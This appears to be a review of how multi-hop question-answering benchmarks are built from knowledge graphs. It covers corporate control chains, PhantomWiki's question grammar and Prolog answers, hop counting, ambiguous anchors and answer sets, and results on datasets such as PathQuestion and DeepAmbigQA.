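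Because control has a threshold, a small change in ownership can reverse the answer. If P's stake in A falls from 60% to 49% in the original example, P's economic share of C drops only from 36% to 32.7%, but P loses control of both A and C. The survey *How LLM Agents Reshape Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that rechecks indirect control after such changes, and mentions a dataset on which models mistook partial ownership for an acquisition. A benchmark designer could use the threshold to build pairs of worlds that differ in one number but have different answers. A model that ignored the percentages would answer correctly for at most one world in each pair.

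### Questions drawn from real companies

Nishat, Coletta and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy*, wrote question templates for an anonymised part of a central bank's ownership graph. The templates cover seven relations, including ownership, control and ultimate control. They ask for an entity ("Who is the ultimate controller of {Y}?"), a yes or no, or a count, such as how many companies own {Y}.

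An ultimate controller is a controller that no other company controls. In one of the paper's examples, AlphaCorp owns 40% of MyBank, and AlphaCorp's subsidiary Alpha2Corp owns another 11%. Their combined 51% gives AlphaCorp control of the bank. But BetaCorp controls AlphaCorp, so BetaCorp is the ultimate controller. A company can have several controllers, one above another. In a graph without cycles, it has at most one ultimate controller, because two unconnected groups can't each hold more than half of the votes.

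These questions may require less reasoning than they appear to. The graph stores control and ultimate control as separate links, so a model might recall the controller as a single fact without adding up any shares. Nishat and colleagues trained three small models on questions from the graph. The best, TinyLlama, matched the reference answer exactly on 77% of the test questions, and on 90% when it also received a numerical representation of the company in the question. Many of the wrong answers were the companies that appeared most often in the data.

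Real records may also be incomplete. Amin (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, built a graph of US companies, their subsidiaries, officers, directors and large shareholders from official filings. US rules let a company leave minor subsidiaries off its list, so a subsidiary may exist even if the graph doesn't show it. Questions that ask for every subsidiary, or for a count, may therefore have wrong reference answers. The maker of an invented graph can guarantee that the list is complete. Amin's test has only 20 questions, five of which combine a person's roles, the subsidiaries of the companies involved and the risks those companies reported. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) also uses a graph to produce some of its test questions.

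*KG-MuLQA* (Tatarinov, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) draws its questions from 170 real credit agreements, the contracts that set the terms of a company's loan. Annotators marked the people, organisations, roles and locations in each agreement. A program turned these annotations into graphs and used templates to produce 20,139 questions. One template asks who holds a given position at the company associated with a given location, which counts as three hops (location, company, position, person). Other templates compare sets, for example by asking which position one person holds and another doesn't.

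The difficulty score is the number of hops plus the number of set operations, plus one if the question has several answers. Among 16 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the best score for word overlap with the reference answer was 0.67 on the easiest questions and 0.37 on the hardest. "Not found" responses rose from 15% at the lowest difficulty level to 77% at the highest.

The levels combine three kinds of difficulty, so extra hops can't be the whole explanation. The agreements also averaged about 84,000 tokens, and each prompt contained up to 50 questions. When Tatarinov and colleagues increased only the number of set operations, scores fell. They also found that models missed links that only the layout implied, such as when a signature block showed which company a person represented.

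Using real documents also limited the questions. Some complicated templates had no valid instances because, for example, nobody in an agreement held three different positions. Someone inventing a company can create such a person.

### Relations that no document states

In *ENTLORE*, Zheng, Wu and Liu (2026) tested whether models could work out relations that a real company's documents leave unstated. They rebuilt the company's graph from its documents, organisational tables and operational records, then released an anonymised and translated set of 2,341 documents. They gave people, projects and customers consistent new names, and shifted all dates by the same number of weeks.

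The graph has 1,153 entities and 3,784 relations. Some of those relations come from the company's own conventions. One rule credits work on a module to the project that contains it:

$$\text{works on}(p, m) \wedge \text{contains}(j, m) \Rightarrow \text{attributed to}(p, j).$$

In the earlier example, one document might say that Ines worked on the login module, while others place that module within Atlas. No document says that Ines worked on Atlas, but this follows from the rule. The models are given the documents but not the rules.

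A program selects part of the graph, runs a query and records the answer and its supporting facts. A language model then words the question as an employee might, without seeing the answer. There are 907 questions: 469 whose answer appears in one document, 204 that combine facts from several documents, and 234 "latent" questions about a relation that no document states. ("Latent" here does not refer to reasoning that a model does without writing it down.) For the latent questions, a scan of the whole collection checks that the relation is not stated under any of the entities' names.

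Zheng and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with seven kinds of access to the documents. The table gives average accuracy across the models.

| Access | One document (%) | Several documents (%) | Latent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Keyword search | 62.4 | 51.4 | 34.0 |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 46.1 | 32.5 | 18.9 |
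| Repeated similarity search by an agent | 48.5 | 35.6 | 13.5 |
| Wiki compiled from the documents | 61.7 | 52.5 | 27.7 |
| Graph extracted from the documents | 63.2 | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| The right documents supplied | 87.4 | 93.8 | 69.6 |

Five of the eight models ran without their reasoning mode in the first three conditions because it had produced many empty answers, so comparisons between rows need some care.

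Even with the right documents, the models gave a wrong answer or none to 30.4% of the latent questions. They failed on 6.2% of the questions that combined stated facts and 12.6% of the questions about a single document, so combining facts was not much of an obstacle when the documents stated all of them.

The 30.4% figure overstates how often models failed to work out a relation, and Zheng and colleagues call it an upper bound. The prompt told models to use only what they had read and not to assert facts absent from the pages, but the answers to latent questions are absent by design. Zheng and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the failures to this instruction. On eight questions that asked how many people had worked on a project, models often listed the right people but declined to give a total because no document stated one. Those eight questions account for about 3.4 of the 30.4 percentage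 points.

Another problem is that the questions depend on rules the model isn't shown. An outsider can't be sure that the company credits module work to the larger project, so a model that declines to draw that conclusion may be reasoning well. With the right documents, accuracy was 84% on questions about which department something belonged to, 66% on questions that used the rule crediting module work to a project, and 59% on questions that added up activity from modules to projects or campaigns. Rerunning the questions with the rules in the prompt would show how many of the remaining errors come from not knowing the rules.

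## Turning a graph into questions with computed answers

A program can turn a graph into questions in two ways. It can pick a path through the graph and describe that path in words, or it can build the form of a question from a grammar and fill in the names and relations. In both cases the answer should come from a search of the whole graph, because a question made from one path may also fit others.

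### Sampling a path

In Finn's family, Ada and Ben are the parents of Cora and Dan, Cora and Eli have a son, Finn, and Dan has a daughter, Gia. To make a three-hop question, a program could start at Gia and take three random steps:

Gia → father of → Dan → sister of → Cora → son of → Finn

It keeps only Gia's name and the three relations and produces the question "Who is the son of the sister of the father of Gia?"

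If a path $P$ starts at an entity $e_0$ and follows the relations $r_1$ to $r_n$, Hernandez and colleagues call $R(P) = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ its *relation sequence*, which leaves out the entities along the way. The question contains only $e_0$ and $R(P)$, so every path with the same start and relations fits it. Sampling a path therefore guarantees that the question has at least one answer, but there may be others. For example, if Dan had another sister with a son, that boy would also be a correct answer, even though he isn't on the sampled path.

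A random walk can also return to someone it has already visited. The daughter of Gia's father is Gia, and Omar is a friend of each of his friends. The designer can stop the sampler from visiting anyone twice, but that only prevents loops in the sampled path. A plain search for the friends of Omar's friends will still return Omar, so the designer has to exclude him from the search results or accept him as an answer.

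It is worth saving the path along with the question. Hernandez and colleagues point out that MetaQA, a large set of film questions with one to three hops, has no recorded path for each question, which makes it hard to check whether a system took the intended route. (CLUTRR also saves its chains, but it makes them by expanding a single relation instead of walking through the graph.)

### Building the question from a grammar

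PhantomWiki, the 2025 generator by Gong and colleagues, uses a grammar to generate questions. Its worlds are larger and more varied than Finn's family. The program grows family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or a child, until the world has the required number of people. It then makes each pair of people friends with a fixed probability. Only friendships can link people in different family trees. Finally, the program gives each person a date of birth consistent with the family tree, one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies.

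The core of the grammar has three rules, in which an arrow means "can become" and a bar means "or":

- S → Who is R?
- R → the \<relation\> of R′
- R′ → R | \<name\>

The last rule can lead back to the second, so the question can grow:

1. Who is R?
2. Who is the \<relation\> of R′?
3. Who is the \<relation\> of the \<relation\> of R′?
4. Who is the \<relation\> of the \<relation\> of \<name\>?

Filling the three slots with "nephew", "father" and "Gia" gives "Who is the nephew of the father of Gia?" The full grammar can also produce questions that start from a description, such as "the person whose hobby is birdwatching", and questions about an attribute ("What is the job of ...?") or a number ("How many brothers does ... have?").

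A depth setting stops the expansion. At the depth of 20 that Gong and colleagues used, the grammar produces 50 templates, of which 17 ask for a person, 16 for an attribute and 17 for a number. The longest template has nine relation words. Half start from a name and half from a description. Because every template is a single chain without branches, the number of templates grows only linearly with depth, and most of the variety comes from filling the slots.

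A grammar gives the designer an even spread of question forms, but it ignores the graph, so it can produce questions with no answer, such as the earlier one about the brother of Gia's mother. PhantomWiki therefore combines the two methods by taking a template from the grammar and walking through the graph to fill it.

This walk affects who becomes an answer. In *PhantomEnvironments*, a later project from the same group, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) report that the default sampler always starts from the same end of the chain. They argue that this too often selects people at the edge of the graph as answers, such as the youngest members of a family and those with few friends. For friendships, the walk can instead favor people with many friends. If one person has four friends who have no other friends, a single step from a randomly chosen member of this group ends at that person four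 times out of five.

Their replacement picks a random position in the chain, puts a random person there and extends the chain in both directions. It then runs the full query and keeps the question only if it has exactly one answer. In a world of 10,000 people, the program rejects fewer than 30% of attempts at chains of up to four relations, and a larger share at chains longer than five. This filter presumably also changes the mix of relations, since "mother of" leads to one person and "friend of" often leads to several.

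### Computing the answer

PhantomWiki computes its answers in Prolog, a logic programming language. A fact such as "The mother of Alice is Charlotte" becomes `mother("Alice", "Charlotte")`. Replacing a name with a variable turns the fact into a query, so given `mother("Alice", X)`, Prolog finds every X who is Alice's mother.

Each rule of the question grammar has a matching piece of query, which lets the program write the question and the query in parallel. "Who is the nephew of the father of Gia?" becomes

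`nephew(X1, Y), father("Gia", X1)`

where the comma means "and". The query needs a definition of "nephew", which PhantomWiki supplies as a rule:

`nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y)`

In words, Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A, and A has a son Y. One can solve the query by hand, starting with the part that contains a name:

1. The father of Gia is Dan, so X1 is Dan.
2. The rest of the query is now `nephew("Dan", Y)`, which the rule expands to `sibling("Dan", A), son(A, Y)`.
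3. Dan's only sibling is Cora, so A is Cora.
4. Cora's only son is Finn, so Y is Finn.

After finding a match, Prolog returns to each earlier choice and tries the alternatives, so if Cora had a second son, it would find him too. Here there are no alternatives, so the answer set is {Finn}. When two routes lead to the same person, Prolog can return that person twice, so a program has to remove duplicates before it counts the answers to a "How many" question.

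The answer is exact, but only relative to the stored facts and rules. PhantomWiki's rule counts a sibling's son as a nephew but not the son of a spouse's sibling. Gia is the daughter of Eli's wife's brother, so a similar rule for "niece" would exclude her, although many English speakers would call her Eli's niece. A model that followed ordinary usage could be marked wrong.

The computation takes little time. With a grammar depth of 10, generating a world of 100,000 people and its questions took less than six minutes on eight processor cores. A world of a million people took just under four hours, three and a half of which went to the questions.

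### Why counting hops is not simple

The number of relation words in a question isn't always the number of steps needed to answer it. PhantomWiki's articles state only immediate relations, such as parents, siblings, children and spouses. "Nephew" therefore takes two steps (sibling, son) and "second cousin" takes five (parent, parent, sibling, child, child). If $c(r)$ is the number of stored links that relation word $r$ stands for, a chain of $k$ relation words takes

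$$c(r_1) + c(r_2) + \dots + c(r_k)$$

steps. For the nephew of Gia's father, this is 2 + 1 = 3.

Three questions about Gia have the same answer, Finn, and can be answered by following the same path through the graph, but they contain different numbers of relation words.

| Question | Relation words | Steps if the graph stores siblings | Steps if it stores only parents and children |
|---|---|---|---|
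| Who is the cousin of Gia? | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Who is the nephew of the father of Gia? | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Who is the son of the sister of the father of Gia? | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last column is higher because, without a sibling link, the solver has to go from Dan up to Ada or Ben, then down to Cora. "Three-hop" scores from different benchmarks may therefore not be comparable.

The number of steps also doesn't show how much a solver has to read. One worked example in PhantomWiki's prompts involves finding the cousin of a character called Barabara Beltran. "Cousin" takes three steps, but she has two parents and each of them has a sibling, so the solver has to check five articles: hers, her parents' and those of her parents' siblings. One of those siblings has no children, but the solver has to check the article to find that out.

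A question can also take fewer steps than its author intended. "Who is the husband of the mother of Finn?" looks like two hops, through Cora to Eli. But if every mother in the invented world is married to her children's father, the answer is Finn's father, which is one stored fact. Other questions have several complete routes to the answer. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, lists every minimal proof for each problem. A kinship benchmark could search for the shortest valid route and record its length alongside the intended length.

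Gong's group later simplified the count in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* by limiting PhantomWiki's questions to immediate family and friends and removing the "How many" questions, so that a question of difficulty $d$ requires hopping through exactly $d$ documents. This measures the length of the chain, but answering a question can require reading more articles. If David has three friends, finding all the friends of his friends means reading four articles, his and his friends', although the chain has only two hops.

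### Putting the facts and questions into words

The model under test receives only sentences, not the graph or the Prolog facts, so any mistake in the sentences can make a computed answer wrong. In preliminary tests, Gong and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, write PhantomWiki's articles. They found factual errors, so they used templates instead. The templates are reliable but produce clumsy sentences, such as "The job of David is a farmer". The resulting articles average about 160 tokens.

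Templates also remove much of the reading difficulty found in CLUTRR's crowd-written stories. This helps when measuring chaining, but predicting performance on real documents requires more varied language. A designer could have a model write the text, then extract the facts from it and compare them with the graph, although extraction errors would make this check less reliable.

The wording of a question also determines the order in which the relations appear. "Who is Finn's mother's brother?" gives them in the order the solver follows them, from Finn to his mother to her brother. "Who is the brother of the mother of Finn?" gives them in reverse, with Finn at the end. PhantomWiki's questions use the "of" form, while its articles mix the two ("Dino Beltran's sibling is ..." and "The brother of Dino Beltran is ..."). Both forms correspond to the same query, so a benchmark can include both and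 compare the scores. Hernandez and colleagues added paraphrased questions to their datasets for a similar purpose.

Descriptions can make a question ambiguous. In "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice whose hobby is reading?", the person who likes reading could be the friend, the parent or Alice. Kabra and colleagues put the description directly after the word it applies to, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" The wording is awkward, but it makes clear that the friend is the one who likes reading.

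The order of the facts may matter too. If a short story lists the links in the order of the chain, a solver can follow them by reading straight through. PhantomWiki groups facts by person, with sections for family, friends and attributes, so following a chain usually means jumping between articles. A designer can test the effect of order by shuffling the facts and keeping the question the same.

Most of the text in a PhantomWiki prompt consists of distractors. A three-hop question may need only three articles, which leaves 47 unneeded ones in a world of 50 people and 497 in a world of 500. The length of the chain and the size of the world are therefore PhantomWiki's two main difficulty settings.

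### PhantomWiki's results in 2025

Gong and colleagues varied both settings in an experiment on four models of the time. They generated worlds of 50, 500 and 5,000 people, with three random seeds for each size. Each world had 500 questions, ten from every template. They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for an incomplete list of answers.

Gong and colleagues gave models the facts in three ways. A model received every article in the prompt, received only the four articles that a search program ranked as most relevant to the question, or acted as an agent that looked up articles one at a time. In the first two conditions, they tried both a direct prompt and a prompt with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The table gives F1 scores in percent, from the paper's preprint.

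| People | Model | All articles, direct | All articles, worked examples | Four articles, direct | Four articles, worked examples | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 42 | 52 | 17 | 16 | 5 |
| 50 | GPT-4o | 27 | 51 | 21 | 14 | 39 |
| 50 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28 | 35 | 20 | 13 | 31 |
| 50 | Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 48 | 18 | 20 | 36 |
| 500 | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 18 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
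| 500 | GPT-4o | 17 | 41 | 14 | 7 | 37 |
| 500 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 27 |
| 500 | Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 26 | 11 | 12 | 36 |
| 5,000 | DeepSeek-R1-32B | too long | too long | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 5,000 | GPT-4o | too long | too long | 10 | 7 | 37 |
| 5,000 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | too long | too long | 9 | 5 | 23 |
| 5,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | too long | too long | 8 | 9 | 31 |

In the text of their preprint, Gong and colleagues call GPT-4o with worked examples the best system in the smallest worlds, but in their table DeepSeek-R1-32B scores slightly higher, at 52.4 against 50.7. The gap is too small to matter, since DeepSeek's average has a standard error of 2.6 points. To save money, they also ran GPT-4o on fewer than three seeds in most conditions.

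The worked examples nearly doubled the scores of GPT-4o and Llama in the smallest worlds. The direct prompt told models to give only the answer, so most of them could not write out intermediate steps. DeepSeek-R1-32B still reasons before answering, which probably explains its lead with that prompt. The worked examples let the other models write out their steps, but they also define terms such as "uncle" and "cousin", which may account for part of the improvement. Both prompts also asked for a name or a list of names, although two-thirds of the templates ask for an attribute or a number.

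With four retrieved articles, F1 was near zero on questions that needed five or more steps. Gong and colleagues attribute this to searching only once, before any reasoning. A search for "the nephew of the friend of David" can find David's article, but nothing in the question identifies the friend's article. The limit of four articles must also have contributed, since a five-step chain usually involves five articles.

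The agent could read David's article, find the friend's name and then look up the friend. GPT-4o's score as an agent fell only from 39 to 37 as the number of people grew from 50 to 5,000. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored about 5 or less at every size, which Gong and colleagues attribute to poor use of the tools.

Every method did worse as questions needed more steps. When the prompt contained all the articles of a 50-person world, F1 was almost perfect on the easiest questions and near zero at about 15 steps. Some decline is inevitable because each step is another chance to make a mistake, but this fall was too steep for occasional mistakes to explain. A model that got 98% of single steps right, with independent errors, would still complete $0.98^{15} \approx 74\%$ of 15-step chains. Long chains also tend to have more answers to list, and the 4,096-token limit on each response may have cut off some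 of the longest reasoning.

Because of this steep fall, the averages in the table also depend heavily on the mix of questions. Using ten questions from each template makes chains of eight relation words about as common as chains of one. The same models would have scored higher with a shallower grammar.

Increasing the world size also tests more than finding facts among distractors. There are about 600 hobbies, so a person's hobby is usually unique in a world of 50 people but shared with about eight others in a world of 5,000. Half of the templates start from a description like a person's hobby, so in larger worlds many questions have more starting points to follow, as well as more text to search.

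These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. The group's two 2026 papers use PhantomWiki mainly to train small models, so they don't show how the best current models would score on the original 500-question tests.

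## Ambiguous starting points and questions with several answers

A question can have more answers than its designer intended, and there are four common reasons. The examples below use Finn's family, in which Ada and Ben are the grandparents of Finn and Gia.

| Reason | Question | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shared name | Who is the mother of Finn? | Another boy in the world also has the name Finn |
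| Shared description | Who is the father of the person whose hobby is chess? | Finn and Gia both play chess |
| Relation with several values | Who is the child of Ada? | Ada has two children |
| Word with several readings | Who is the uncle of Gia? | Eli is her aunt's husband, and it's unclear whether he counts |

Only shared names and shared descriptions cause *anchor ambiguity*, in which the start of the question fits more than one entity. The question about Ada's child has a clear starting point but two correct answers, which is a fault only if the benchmark expects one name. The two cases need different remedies. For example, if everyone had a unique name, the question about Ada's child would still have two answers.

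### Names and descriptions that fit several people

Shared names make some questions ambiguous in question sets about real people. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 collections by hand. WebQSP, a widely used collection, includes a question about what George Wilson does for a living, but the name could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, another in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace*, or any of several athletes. Across the 16 collections, an average of 57% of the sampled items were correct. The errors included wrong and outdated answers as well as ambiguous questions.

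The maker of an invented world can give everyone a different name, as Gong and colleagues did in their PhantomWiki experiments. The program has to check which names are already in use, because random draws can repeat a name even when the list is long. PhantomWiki can produce about 15 million full names, but if 5,000 people were named at random from that list, the chance of at least one repeat would be over 50%.

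Descriptions such as "the person whose hobby is birdwatching" are harder to keep unique. PhantomWiki gives each person one of about 600 hobbies at random, so the chance that one particular stranger does *not* share the intended person's hobby is 599/600. In a world of $n$ people, the chance that at least one of the others does share it is therefore

$$1 - \left(\frac{599}{600}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The same calculation works for jobs, of which there are about 300, and for the 180,000 combinations of a hobby and a job.

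| People in the world | Hobby fits someone else | Job fits someone else | Hobby and job both fit someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 15% | 0.03% |
| 500 | 56% | 81% | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 3% |

A larger world can lengthen the correct answer as well as the text to be searched. With 5,000 people, a complete answer to the question about the chess player's father may have to list nine fathers, so a lower score could be due to the longer answer as well as the extra text. A designer who wants to test only the search could describe people by both hobby and job, which keeps the starting point unique in 97% of cases even in the largest world, and discard the cases that are still ambiguous.

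PhantomWiki labels these questions correctly because its Prolog program returns every match. One worked example in its prompts is a question about the date of birth of the person whose hobby is meteorology, and the answer gives two dates. In that world of only 25 people, any given person has a 4% chance of sharing a hobby with someone else, but the chance that at least one pair shares a hobby is about 40%.

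Still, "the person" sounds like one person, so a model might stop after the first match. The worked examples show that it shouldn't stop there, but the direct prompt says only that an answer may be a list of names. Gong and colleagues also plotted scores for questions with a single answer, which removes the effect of long lists. These questions can still have more than one starting point, since two siblings who both play chess have the same father.

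### When one hop leads to several people

These three questions all begin with the same hop, from Ada to her children.

| Question | After the first hop | Answer set |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the child of the child of Ada? | Cora, Dan | Finn, Gia |
| Who is the father of the child of Ada? | Cora, Dan | Ben |
| Who is the mother of the child of Ada? | Cora, Dan | Ada |

A solver has to follow both of Ada's children to find both grandchildren, but it can follow either child to find the children's father, because both lead to Ben. A program that checks only the number of final answers won't detect that the middle step had two values.

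The answer to the question about the mother is the person the question starts from. A model can get it right without any reasoning steps by repeating the only name in the question, even though the question counts as two hops.

Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, found that 9.4% of the test questions in the KGQAGen-10k collection mentioned their own answer. Zhang and colleagues built that collection after their audit to avoid the faults of the older ones. Cattaneo and colleagues prevented the problem in their own dataset by requiring that the facts behind each question form a tree, without cycles. Their test set also includes only questions in which every named entity is needed to find the answer.

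In an invented family, a program can compute all the answers to a question and reject the question if they include the anchor, the person it starts from. The program can instead exclude the anchor from the answers, but then the question should say so. Read literally, "Who is the child of the father of Dan?" has two answers, Cora and Dan. Adding "other than Dan" leaves only Cora. The only answer to "Who is the mother of Ada's child?" is Ada, so excluding the anchor leaves no answer, and the designer has to drop the question.

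### Words with several readings

Graph databases often store several relations that could match one everyday word. *AmbiGraph-Eval* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an architect's "contributions", which might mean designs or projects. The test has 560 questions, 336 of them ambiguous by the paper's own count. For an ambiguous question, a model had to write a separate database query for each reading, and the queries together had to return every valid result. GPT-4o, the best of nine models, succeeded on 77% of the whole set. Models from 2024 also made syntax errors in this task, so not all the failures were due to ambiguity.

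Translation can make a question ambiguous even if the original didn't seem to be. Hindi has different words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, so a translator of "uncle" must know which is meant. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) covers 25 relations that have their own word in at least one of Hindi, Tamil and Korean. It has models write birthday greetings and wedding invitations from prompts that sometimes leave the exact relation unspecified, to test whether the models ask, offer several terms or fall back on a common one. Anyone translating a kinship benchmark faces the same choice in every template that uses such a term.

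An ambiguity in one hop can also hide an ambiguity in the next. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "What is the best-selling pickup sold by the manufacturer of the 'Mustang'?" The Mustang could be Ford's car or Fender's guitar, and a pickup could be a truck or the part of an electric guitar that senses its strings. A reader who thinks only of the car is unlikely to notice that "pickup" has a second meaning.

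Ambiguous multi-hop questions aren't rare. In a sample of 2,085 questions people had asked chatbots, Park and colleagues counted 647 multi-hop questions, of which 277 (43%) were ambiguous. In the MuSiQue collection, the questions that a panel of language models judged ambiguous averaged 2.4 hops, compared with 2.1 for the others. This is consistent with each hop adding another chance for ambiguity, although the result depends on the models' judgement of what counts as ambiguous.

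### What each remedy costs

Unique names are easy to generate, but they solve only the problem of shared names. They also remove a task that real documents require, working out which of two people with the same name a sentence is about.

A more general remedy is to compute every question's answer set and reject questions with more than one answer, as Kabra and colleagues do in PhantomWiki's worlds. Such checks can take a lot of computation when a language model writes the questions. In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from 20,000 Wikidata entities and kept 6,588 questions, using about 17.5 model calls for each one. They rejected questions for several reasons, including ambiguity, and capped the number of answers instead of requiring exactly one.

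Their method can introduce extra answers when it lengthens a question. The program replaces a named entity with a smaller question that has this entity as an answer. In Finn's family, it could replace "Cora" in "Who is the son of Cora?" with "the child of Ada". But Dan is also a child of Ada, so if he had a son, the longer question would have two answers. Sun and colleagues prove that the original answer always remains correct after such a replacement. The proof doesn't rule out new answers, so the program searches the whole graph again afterwards.

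Rejecting questions also changes which people and relations remain. Suppose a designer keeps a "Who is the child of ...?" question only if it has one answer. In Finn's family, the questions about Ada and Ben are dropped because they have two children, Cora and Dan. The questions about Cora and Eli (answer: Finn) and Dan (answer: Gia) stay. Every remaining answer is therefore an only child, so Cora and Dan are never answers.

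The effect grows with the number of hops. If everyone in a world has one, two or three children with equal probability, "Who is the child of the child of ...?" has a single answer one time in nine, while "Who is the mother of the mother of ...?" has a single answer whenever both mothers are in the graph. A designer who starts with equal numbers of the two would have about nine times as many grandmother questions as grandchild questions after filtering. Strict filtering can also remove all the long chains, as it did for CLUTRR in *Less but Sufficient*.

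Designers can avoid most rejections by using only single-valued relations, but this leaves few questions. With "mother of" and "father of", Finn's family yields four two-hop questions that have an answer, and the answer is always Ada or Ben. Adding "husband of" and "wife of" gives more questions, but some of them lead back to the anchor, such as "the husband of the wife of Ben".

The designer can also keep ambiguous questions and change what counts as a correct response. The family-tree prompt in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to answer "Unknown" if the context doesn't determine a unique answer. This tests whether the model can recognize ambiguous questions, but a model that fails to follow the relationships may also answer "Unknown" and be marked correct. The prompt also states that everyone in the family is female, so the model never has to guess anyone's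 sex.

In the project that turned Hinton's families into multi-hop questions, Hernandez and colleagues made a single-answer dataset and a multi-answer dataset. The single-answer dataset keeps a chain only if it leads to one valid answer, as "Who established Miu Miu?" does. The multi-answer dataset keeps questions such as "Who established Apple Inc.?" and gives credit for any valid answer. This makes questions with many answers easier to get right by luck. Requiring all the answers avoids that problem, but the score then also depends on completeness.

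### PathQuestion: the same questions in a larger graph

A question may have one answer only because its graph leaves the others out. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* for two question collections from 2018, PathQuestion and PathQuestion-Large. Both collections use templates to turn chains of two or three relations from Freebase, a large database of real-world facts, into questions. Each comes with a small graph, filtered to suit the questions, and a larger source graph.

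Hernandez and colleagues replaced the small graph with the large one and kept the questions, anchors, expected answers and relation chains the same. This increased the number of facts from 3,377 to 375,444 for PathQuestion and from 5,597 to 831,940 for PathQuestion-Large.

They grouped different wordings of the same question into families, then followed each relation chain in the larger graph. This added answers to 2,158 of 2,923 families (74%) in PathQuestion and 633 of 1,530 (41%) in PathQuestion-Large, and removed none of the expected answers. Among the test questions, the average number of answers rose from 1.1 to 3.2 in PathQuestion and from 1.1 to 8.4 in PathQuestion-Large.

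One question is about the child of the parent of Shah Shuja, a Mughal prince. In the small graph, the only answer is Shah Shuja himself. The large graph adds his brothers Aurangzeb, Dara Shikoh and Murad Baksh, the answers most readers would have expected. Another question, in clumsy template English, is about the parents of the award nominations of *Spider-Man 2*. The small graph links the film to its director, Sam Raimi, so the answers are his parents. The large graph also links it to the writer Michael Chabon, which adds his parents to the answers.

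Shah Shuja's question is one of many that return to their anchor. The anchor is among the expected answers in 33.0% of PathQuestion-Large records and 38.0% of its three-hop records, compared with 2.8% of all PathQuestion records. If any valid answer counts, a program that always repeated the name in the question would get about a third of PathQuestion-Large right without using the graph. About 95% of the three-hop paths in PathQuestion-Large also visit some entity more than once, so a three-hop score on this collection is weak evidence of three-hop reasoning. For example, one question asks for the recording of the recording of Robin Hood's recording, and its path never leaves Robin Hood.

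Hernandez and colleagues tested how the larger graph affected performance by having systems start at the anchor in each graph and follow up to three links, choosing them one at a time. They used three small language models without extra training and MINERVA, a navigation program they trained separately on each graph. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each system ended at an accepted answer.

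| System | PathQuestion, small graph | Large graph | Large graph, new answers accepted | PathQuestion-Large, small graph | Large graph | Large graph, new answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63.9 | 31.4 | 47.8 | 81.2 | 30.5 | 47.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 58.0 | 30.3 | 48.7 | 76.6 | 40.9 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0 | 28.9 | 47.3 | 76.9 | 39.0 | 56.2 |
| MINERVA | 83.5 | 54.8 | 70.1 | 94.1 | 83.0 | 84.0 |

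Every system did worse in the larger graph. For the language models, counting the new answers as correct recovered between a third and two-thirds of the loss, so a good part of the apparent failure came from an incomplete answer list. Some of that recovery may be luck, because a guess is more likely to match a longer list. Even a random walk through PathQuestion's large graph improved from 7% to 12% when the new answers counted.

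Much of the remaining loss probably comes from the harder search. The average number of links to choose from along the expected paths rose from about 4 to 11 in PathQuestion and from 4 to 154 in PathQuestion-Large. The larger graph therefore changed both the question and the search, as adding people does in PhantomWiki.

The new answers fit the relation chains but don't always fit the words of the question. Some PathQuestion templates express a gender-neutral relation with a gendered word. One question is about the sex of Claudius's husband, although the spouse on the recorded path is a woman, Aelia Paetina. In PathQuestion-Large, ten phrases each stand for more than one relation, and "genre" stands for five, covering books, films, albums and two kinds of broadcast. A model that interprets such a question reasonably may follow a different path from the recorded one.

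### DeepAmbigQA: finding every answer

Asking for all answers removes the need to reject questions, but models often give incomplete lists. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,600 questions about real entities. Half of the questions contain a name that several entities share. One asks which films were directed by a cast member of *City of God*, the title of both a 2002 film and a 2011 film.

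A program builds each question as a series of operations, such as finding a film's cast and then the films those people directed. When a name belongs to several entities, the program runs the series once for each entity and records the answers separately. Questions with shared names average 3.3 possible readings and 10.3 answers in total, while the others average 8.8 answers.

Ten models answered the questions using a Wikipedia search tool. Ji and colleagues measured precision (the share of the model's answers that were correct), recall (the share of the correct answers that the model gave) and exact match (the share of questions for which the model gave a complete and correct list).

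| Model | Precision, unique names | Precision, shared names | Recall, unique names | Recall, shared names | Exact match, unique names | Exact match, shared names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
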